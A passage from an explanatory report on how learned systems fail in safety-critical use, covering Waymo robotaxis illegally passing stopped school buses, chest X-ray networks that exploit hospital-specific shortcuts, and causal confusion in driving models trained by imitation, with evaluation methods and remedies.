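At least one other violation had occurred between the installation and 12 January. On 1 December a Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. By mid-January the district's count of violations had risen to 24. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and later added an incident from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported.

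The following table sets these counts against the approximate number of school weeks in each period, allowing for the usual holidays.

| Period | Waymo violations in Austin | School weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Mid-January to end of March 2026 | At least 1 | 10 | Unknown |
| April to early November 2026 | No citations, according to Waymo | 20 | 0 |

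The rate roughly halved after the fix, but there were too few violations to establish an improvement. If nothing had changed, one would expect about nine violations in the second period, and a drop as large as the observed one would occur by chance about one time in six.

Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is much better evidence, if it is correct. Even at 0.8 violations a week, Austin's cameras would have recorded about 16 in the last period, so a count of zero would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The improvement probably came from changes made after the November fix, since violations continued for at least four months after it. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at a Senate hearing that the company was developing further fixes and had already installed some, according to The Verge (2026).

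Citations are an incomplete measure, however, because someone has to record the violation and issue the ticket. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a car pass a stopped bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo has said it will answer NHTSA's questions.

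NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and the public figures are hard to reconcile with its statement. Austin alone documented 19 violations before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, but local reports describe only about six in Austin. Either the agency knows of many unpublicized incidents, or it left out some of the early ones. Its filing lists only eight citations from Austin.

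The larger number of incidents after the fix also does not mean that the cars got worse. The year since the fix is several times as long as the two months when the faulty release was in wide use, and NHTSA's information request in December required Waymo to report incidents that might otherwise have stayed private. Without knowing how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period, nobody outside the company and the agency can calculate the incident rate.

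### Collisions and human drivers

Waymo stated in its filing that the fault caused no collisions, and no published evidence contradicts this. It also stated that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. Both points are relevant to the risk, but a few dozen passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Vehicles illegally pass Austin's school buses just over 7,000 times a year, and presumably the great majority of those passes hurt nobody either.

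Working sensors also cannot detect a child who is completely hidden. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles near a school. The car was travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), and she reported minor injuries. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports Waymo's statement that the car braked to below 6 mph before it hit her. No school bus was involved. The collision illustrates how much fast braking can reduce harm, and why the law makes drivers wait at a stopped school bus even when they see nobody.

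In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, and that after the November update they handled school buses better than people do. The crash figure is an average over all driving, so it doesn't show how the cars perform around school buses. The school bus claim is directly relevant, but Waymo gave no figures in the article to support it.

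Human drivers also did poorly on East Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles passed the bus and the Waymo car was the first to stop. Waymo's 24 violations are few compared with Austin's yearly total, but human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so a useful comparison needs rates. Before the months without citations, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He does not show the calculation, so neither his estimate nor Waymo's claim settles whose rate is higher.

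Koopman reports that only about 2 per cent of drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. Waymo's cars, by contrast, share their software, so one fault can cause violations across the whole fleet until engineers find it. Sharing software also let Waymo update more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than a driver education campaign could work.

### Testing a fix for a rare situation

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers to test its software, and the company brought two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise different buses and light patterns, but a parking lot lacks many of the conditions on East Oltorf Street, including other drivers who ignored the bus.

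A more convincing test would deliberately vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the type of bus, the state of its lights and arms, and the behaviour of surrounding traffic. It would also include the remote agents, since they can cause a violation too. Engineers should repeat the tests for every later release, because the original fault came from a change to prediction made for another purpose. They should at least replay the known violations through the new software.

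NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. Both are needed to compare violations per encounter before and after an update. The comparison should be made separately for each city, because road layouts and laws differ. It also needs many encounters, because when violations were already rare, a short period without any is weak evidence of improvement.

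Someone also has to find violations without relying on tickets. Waymo could search its driving logs for every stopped bus, and an outside body could compare the results with footage from bus cameras. Waymo's own monitoring identified one early event, on 22 September, but violations accumulated in Austin for almost three months, from 19 August to 14 November. For each violation, NHTSA asked for video, the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, and for further data if these did not explain the car's decision. Such records could show whether a new violation has the same cause as earlier ones.

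Collecting this evidence takes months, and the cars continue to encounter children during that time. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses, or put safety drivers in its cars. Safety drivers during school hours would have let Waymo observe the same encounters with somebody ready to brake.

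## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

The causes of failure are easier to test in chest X-ray models than in the Uber and Waymo cases, where public records do not show how much learned components contributed. Researchers can retrain a network on different data, try it at another hospital, and edit an image to see what changes the output. Two teams that did this, one for pneumonia in 2018 and one for COVID-19 in 2020, found that networks got high scores partly by using features that identify where an X-ray came from.

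### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from three US sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. They trained a convolutional network, which detects small image patterns and combines them into larger ones, to estimate the probability of pneumonia.

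At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

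The table gives the AUC of three networks on patients they had not seen in training.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on data from both did about as well as the one trained there alone. Its advantage on the pooled test, where it scored 0.931, came from comparisons between patients from different hospitals. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the same test.

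The pooled network had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so pooling did not demonstrably harm it, though the comparison is imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. But a developer who saw only the pooled score would expect too much of it. With the threshold set to catch about 95 per cent of cases, the network raised false alarms for 29 per cent of healthy patients in the pooled test and for 77 per cent in Indiana. In Indiana it found 38 of the 39 cases but raised about 2,900 false alarms.

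Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because the network divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty.

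Training a model for a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia more often (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

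These results show that a network can recognise the hospital. To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall, 5 per cent of patients always had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it was 0.899 on the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The inflated internal scores are strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that equal rates improve performance elsewhere is weaker, again because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

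### Why the hospital predicts the label

The hospital where an X-ray is taken is a confounder. Its scanners, markers and image processing affect how the image looks, and its mix of patients and labelling practice affect how often the label is "pneumonia". Features that identify the hospital can therefore predict pneumonia, even if they are in the corner of the image and have nothing to do with the lungs.

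Pneumonia also changes the X-ray directly by making parts of the lungs appear whiter. Radiologists look for this whitening, but a network may instead rely on features of the image that reveal which hospital it came from.

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays. Pneumonia affects 90 per cent of the patients at A and 10 per cent at B. At both hospitals, a sign in the lungs is visible in 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without it.

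| Share of correct answers | Original rates (A 90%, B 10%) | Equal rates (50% each) | Swapped rates (A 10%, B 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" if the lung sign is visible | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "Pneumonia" if the image comes from A | 90% | 50% | 10% |

A network that sees both the hospital clue and the lung sign can still fail in this way. For a patient at hospital A without the sign, the odds of pneumonia are (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent, so "pneumonia" is still the better answer. For a patient at hospital B with the sign, the probability is only 31 per cent, so "no pneumonia" is better. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore uses only the hospital and ignores the lungs. If the hospitals' pneumonia rates swap, the rule's accuracy falls from 90 to 10 per cent, even though neither the disease nor the scanners have changed.

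Taking the hospital into account can be reasonable, since a doctor at A should also suspect pneumonia more readily than a doctor at B. But a doctor who does so and then consults the network will unknowingly count the same fact twice.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In 2020, researchers rushed to build COVID-19 detectors and often took all positive images from one collection and all negative images from another, the extreme case of the example above, with rates of 100 and 0 per cent. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on data assembled this way to see what the networks would learn, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

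Their Dataset I combined 112,120 COVID-negative images from NIH with 408 positive ones that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. Dataset II was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. The team left out side views and images of patients lying down.

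Networks trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on Dataset II. The researchers describe this as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is correct if measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing. The AUC of networks trained on Dataset II fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, so a shared region was not enough to prevent shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so infected patients with normal lungs could not fully explain it.

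To identify the shortcuts, the team used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often text markers, arrows, image edges or the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The network changed the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the other class.

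The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the text markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, about a millionfold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

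*The pitfalls of using open data*, a 2021 study of three published COVID-19 detectors, reports AUCs above 0.93 on the usual test data and a clear drop on outside data. In a clinical review of 500 heatmaps, the networks commonly focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lung areas typical of the disease.

These detectors probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research.

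### What heatmaps can and cannot do

One common heatmap follows from how many X-ray networks compute their score. Their last layers divide the image into a grid, for example of 7 × 7 cells. For each cell (i, j) the network has calculated the strength X of several features k, and each feature has a weight B for the diagnosis. The evidence in a cell is

Y(i, j) = Σ B(k) · X(k, i, j) + B₀, summed over the features k.

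The network's score is the average of Y over all 49 cells, and the heatmap shows the 49 values. DeGrave and colleagues used a different method, which gradually turns reference images into the image being explained and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

Developers often propose showing such a map next to each diagnosis, so that a doctor can notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) summarises several reasons to doubt that this works. Some maps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, so they cannot explain what it learned. In a randomised study of clinicians, explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. When the score is the average of the map, the map provides no independent evidence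 about the score.

To test the proposal, they trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design, on NIH images. They evaluated 303,768 decisions by each model on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. In 57.5 per cent of the Stanford cases, the brightest point of the convolutional network's heatmap was inside the abnormality that radiologists had outlined. The figure was 38.1 per cent for the transformer and 88.8 per cent for radiologists who marked a single point.

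Chapagai and colleagues scored the plausibility of each map by dividing the share of its highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. They then tried to detect errors with this score, with the network's confidence, and with both. Adding the score to confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than about 0.01. For the convolutional network, it made detection worse in Hanoi, because maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors at NIH but went with fewer in Hanoi. Of the diagnoses this network made in Hanoi, 56.6 per cent were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3 per cent.

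This is consistent with the COVID-19 study, which used heatmaps for a different purpose. DeGrave and colleagues looked for patterns across many images and confirmed them by editing the images. Janizek warned that a network may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. The plausibility measure is also crude because a shortcut, such as a medical device, can lie within the chest. Heatmaps therefore seem useful to developers looking for shortcuts, but there is little evidence that they protect individual patients.

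### Balanced data and outside tests

The most obvious remedy is to break the link between hospital and disease in the training data. Interviewed for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help identify possible confounders. Balancing the data works only for confounders that someone has identified, and equal disease rates across hospitals would not have removed the difference between Mount Sinai's departments.

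When all the positive cases come from one source, no later correction can fully replace better data. Some training methods try to remove all information about the source from the network's features. If source and disease coincide perfectly, this also removes the information about the disease.

More training images do not reliably substitute for more detailed annotation. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), adding images from a large outside collection considerably lowered a network's performance on four of nine diseases at the original site. A second network, which learned from the marked locations of abnormalities as well as from labels for whole images, did better at outside hospitals, but this approach requires radiologists to mark the images.

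Testing at another hospital would have revealed that the COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts, but it can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. As in the asthma example, the treatment distorts the data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so part of the 0.76 may also come from shortcuts. They infer, without measuring it, that genuine signs of COVID-19 explain only a minority of the performance.

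External tests and searches for shortcuts therefore assess different things, and developers do not always do both. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a study of COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, tested its model at an outside hospital but acknowledges that it did not check whether the model relied on markers, borders or regions outside the lungs.

### Training across environments

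Other remedies change the training method. A developer can treat each hospital as a separate environment and look for features that work in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that allow the same final classifier to be the best one in every environment. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss in the group where the model does worst, instead of the average loss.

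Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared such methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images, none of them medical. Each method got the same network and the same tuning effort. None beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a test of finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Ordinary training reached about 93 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals and 70 per cent at the new hospital, where the group-based method reached 68 per cent and invariant risk minimisation 64 per cent. Results varied by several points between retrained copies of the same model, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither method showed any sign of improving on ordinary training.

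One reason may be that the methods need many environments to separate stable features from accidental ones, and the training data in this test came from only three hospitals. Varying disease rates add another difficulty, because even the right feature does not lead to the same prediction everywhere. In the invented example above, a visible lung sign means a 97 per cent probability of pneumonia at A and 31 per cent at B.

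Methods that target a known shortcut have done better. Janizek, Erion and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), found that an ordinary pneumonia classifier trained at Stanford had an AUC of 0.703 on images from another hospital. Performance there improved when they trained the classifier to prevent a second network from predicting the direction of the X-ray beam from the classifier's output. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), randomly varied features that differ between sites for irrelevant reasons, such as the colour of the stain on tissue slides. This improved on the best earlier results by 3 to 15 percentage points on three datasets. Both methods required the researchers to know which features to neutralise.

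Causal models would make such knowledge explicit. Valentin proposes a network for locating an aircraft on a runway that stores the aircraft's sideways offset and rotation separately from irrelevant variables such as the time of day, so that engineers can test whether the network has mixed the relevant variables with the irrelevant ones. Other methods intervene on individual neurons to find and adjust those that cause an error. Vares and Johnson (2025) review several of these in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* and are optimistic, but the limitations they list are serious. The methods need a lot of computing, some reduce accuracy, and one was evaluated only on a small set of handwritten digits. Without a standard benchmark, nobody can say whether causal repair generally beats ordinary retraining.

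### Is the limit in the networks or in the data?

Researchers disagree about what these failures imply for deep learning. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) distinguish limits that come from a network's "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from limits in its "nature". They place the lack of causal reasoning in the second group, which they expect to be harder to remove. Their view agrees with Pearl's argument about the limits of observation.

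Janizek's team found that the choice of architecture had little effect, "whereas working with the data, and changing the data" had a large one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this finding. Networks with five different architectures, trained to detect differences in contrast and sharpness between the positive and negative images of a dataset, performed about equally well, which suggests that these shortcuts come from the dataset.

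The best evidence for this side is a detector that worked at other sites too, described in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022). It was trained on carefully selected images from a single source and tested on four clinical datasets with 15,097 patients. Its AUC was about 0.8 both at its own site and elsewhere, which is far below the 0.99 of the earlier detectors and probably closer to what a chest X-ray can show about COVID-19.

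*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, presents a theorem about an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a score. An outsider can change the environment by intervening on any variable that affects the score, or by mixing several such interventions at random, and the agent is told what has changed. The theorem states that if the agent's decisions are optimal under all these changes, those decisions alone are enough to work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, they yield an approximate causal model, and for small shortfalls from optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

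The proof gradually changes the mixture of interventions until the agent switches from one decision to another. At the switching point both decisions must be equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model.

The result also assumes that the decision does not influence the other variables that determine the score, which is true of naming a disease but not of treating it. It further assumes that no single decision is best under every change, since otherwise the agent could ignore its environment. Even then, the theorem allows rare exceptions in which the probabilities cancel out exactly.

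The theorem implies that no collection of shortcuts, however large, can make a network robust to every change of scanner, patient mix and labelling practice. It does not settle the dispute, because it neither rules out that deep networks can learn a causal model nor shows how to train one. A detector that only has to work at ten similar hospitals faces far fewer changes than the theorem assumes and may not need a full causal model.

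The X-ray studies suggest that the two positions are closer than they sound. The same kind of network relied on the hospital when disease rates differed between hospitals and much less when they were equal, so the architecture did not force it to take the shortcut. But people knew which rates to equalise from understanding how hospitals produce X-rays, not from anything in the images. Better data can therefore solve the problem to the extent that someone knows what would make the data better for the task.

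### Shortcuts in current models

Newer networks still perform worse when they move to another hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several architectures on four large public collections and tested each on the others. AUPRC, which reflects how many of the patients a network flags really have the finding, fell more than AUC. It fell by as much as 0.411 for networks trained on one of the collections, though part of this drop may reflect different disease rates, to which AUPRC is sensitive.

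Chapagai and colleagues found that their convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema) well at Stanford, with an AUC above 0.82. At the threshold chosen at NIH, however, it detected only 0.8 per cent of these patients, compared with 42.4 per cent at NIH. A different disease rate alone cannot explain the drop, because the detection rate counts only patients who have the condition. A hospital that checked only the AUC before installing the network would not have noticed the problem. In Hanoi, the average AUC was higher than at NIH, probably because radiologists had labelled the images more carefully.

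Researchers also know little about how shortcuts work inside a network. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats their existence as established but not their mechanism, and tries to locate the parts of a transformer that respond to annotations on chest X-rays.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can also take shortcuts through the text, because a question may suggest its own answer or one answer may be the most common. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the usual benchmarks therefore overstates how well these models use the image. It proposes training them on pairs of similar images with different correct answers, so that they can't rely on the text alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

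In November 2026, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* reported a test that is roughly the reverse of the marker swap. It erases the lesion from an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the lesion, although it may have used another real sign of disease that the editing left in place. A hospital could run a similar test on its own images before installing a model, without access to the model's weights or training data.

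## Driving models trained on human driving: wrong causes and stated reasons

A model that drives a car influences its own future inputs, unlike a chest X-ray model, whose answer for one patient doesn't affect the next image it receives. The driving model's steering and braking change what the cameras record a moment later, so a shortcut that works on recorded driving can fail as soon as the model takes control.

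Many driving models learn by imitation. Developers record people driving and train a network to output what the driver did in each situation. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The input is the camera image and perhaps the car's speed, and the target is the driver's steering, acceleration and braking. The approach suits end-to-end driving, which does not use hand-written rules like those in Uber's test car.

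### Braking because the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine illustrate the problem with an imagined car whose camera films both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recorded driving almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered drives well because it has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

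In causal confusion, a model trained by imitation fails because it mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's actions for their cause. A typical symptom is that giving the model more information makes it drive worse.

The confounder is whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. If so, the light is on now and the driver will probably continue to brake. When the network takes over, its own earlier actions replace the driver's, and the correlation between the light and braking no longer holds. A robust model needs P(action | do(light)), which describes how the driver would respond if somebody switched the light on by hand. A driver would ignore it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, getting such probabilities right requires knowing which inputs cause the expert's actions.

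They tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One version of each task included the expert's previous action in the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other version left it out or replaced it with noise. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all networks had almost no error on expert data held out from training. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but scored fewer points.

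De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than a model without them (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When the two models drove, the one that received past positions covered about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though collisions varied a lot between runs.

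### Finding the causes by experiment

Each of the n input features either is or is not a cause of the expert's actions, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all. During training, a random mask hides some of the features, and the network receives the mask as an additional input. After training, each mask produces a different way of driving.

The method then uses experiments to identify the right mask. It can let the network act with different masks and favour those that earn higher scores, or it can find situations where the masks lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there. Trying every mask would take too long, so the method assumes that each feature contributes separately to the result and estimates these contributions by linear regression.

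On the two control tasks, both options identified the true causes. Acting with different masks took only tens of attempts. Asking the expert required far fewer answers than DAgger, an established method in which an expert labels the situations that a partly trained model's actions lead to. To reach a similar score, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, acting with different masks improved all three results, but asking the expert did not work.

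The method is hard to apply to a real car. It needs an input already separated into meaningful features, and it did worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the features together. Trying different masks also means putting wrong models in control, which is acceptable in Pong but for a car would require a simulator or a very attentive safety driver.

Later remedies are narrower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with models that repeat the previous action. Because the misleading feature is known in advance, the method needs no trial runs during training. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, by Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), needs neither an expert's answers nor a score, but it requires choosing the state in which the system starts, and they tested it on two small control problems.

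In November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concluded that each form of causal confusion had so far needed its own fix, that nobody had shown any of these fixes to work on another form, and that the general remedy, DAgger, was expensive. It also mentions a dissenting view that attributes the failures to the shift in inputs after the model takes over rather than to causal confusion. DAgger would help under either explanation, because it collects the expert's answers in situations that the model itself created.

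### Why agreement with recordings hides the fault

Suppose a 10-minute recording contains 6,000 frames, and the driver stops at ten red lights and sets off again each time. A rule that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong only in the 20 frames where the driver switches between going and stopping, so it matches 99.7 per cent of the recording. A model that responds to the traffic lights half a second later than the driver is wrong in 100 frames and matches 98.3 per cent. In a real car, the first rule would repeat its own previous action, so it would never set off from a standstill or stop once moving.

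Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, observed a similar fault in a network trained in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected 100 hours of demonstrations from an automated driver that was given the exact positions of everything in the simulation. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". In the demonstrations, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping, for instance at a red light, the car often failed to start moving again.

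This "inertia problem" got worse with more training data, as a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still. In most conditions, the best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations, which strengthened the misleading correlation.

To reduce this problem, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and a clear road ahead. Some cars still failed to restart, but in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54 to 56 per cent.

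The results also depended on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. When comparing their method with others on an older benchmark, Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five seeds, which can make a method look more reliable than it is.

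### Planning with blank cameras

Testing on recordings is called open-loop testing. At each moment, the model plans a path from the recorded sensor data, and its score is the distance between this path and the one the human then drove. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plan, usually in a simulator, so the plan affects the sensor data the model receives next.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues showed that open-loop scores can depend little on what the cameras see. On nuScenes, a widely used dataset of real driving, they compared two leading planners, UniAD and VAD, with a small network that receives no images, only the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and navigation command.

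| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths hitting another road user or obstacle | Paths crossing the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without images | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, images only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, images and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, images only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
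| VAD, images and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD model with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The network without images did about as well as the leading planners on the first two measures, which were the usual ones. One reason is that 73.9 per cent of the data is driving straight ahead. Another may be that the recorded speed already reflects what the human saw. A driver who notices a pedestrian slows down, so a planner can copy that reaction without detecting the pedestrian, much as the imagined car copied the brake light.

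Planners have good reason to use the car's speed, since a car cannot change speed instantly. The danger is that they may use little else. When Li and colleagues halved the speed given to VAD but left the images intact, its average distance from the human's path rose to 3.19 metres. Blank images added only 0.09 metres, although they increased the collision rate and the rate of leaving the road by at least half. VAD therefore made some use of its cameras, but this had little effect on the distance measure.

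A closed-loop test can reveal differences that an open-loop score doesn't show. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compares two ways of generating a path. On recordings, the better one reduced the error by only 5 per cent, from 0.68 to 0.64 metres. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions, so it can generate the camera images the car would receive after leaving the recorded path. In AlpaSim, the car drove more than twice as far between incidents that were its own fault when it used the better method, 1.27 km against 0.59 km.

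Simulators have weaknesses too. In AlpaSim's tests the other cars and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so nobody brakes for the model or makes room for it. The tests also ignore incidents that occur after the car has moved more than 4 metres from its original path, because the images become unreliable there.

### A model that writes down its reasons

Even a good closed-loop result does not explain why a car acted as it did. The software at Tempe logged an object's class and predicted path, but an end-to-end network may not produce these intermediate results. Heatmaps show at most which parts of an image influenced the network's output. Several developers have therefore built vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path. Before planning, the model can write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

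NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a prominent example. In the published experiments, a language model receives images from two front cameras and the car's own motion, then writes a short reason. A second network turns random noise, in several small steps, into a path for roughly the next six seconds. It has access to the language model's internal representation of the images, the motion and the reason. The path can depend on the reason, but the design doesn't force it to, because the second network can also draw on the images and motion.

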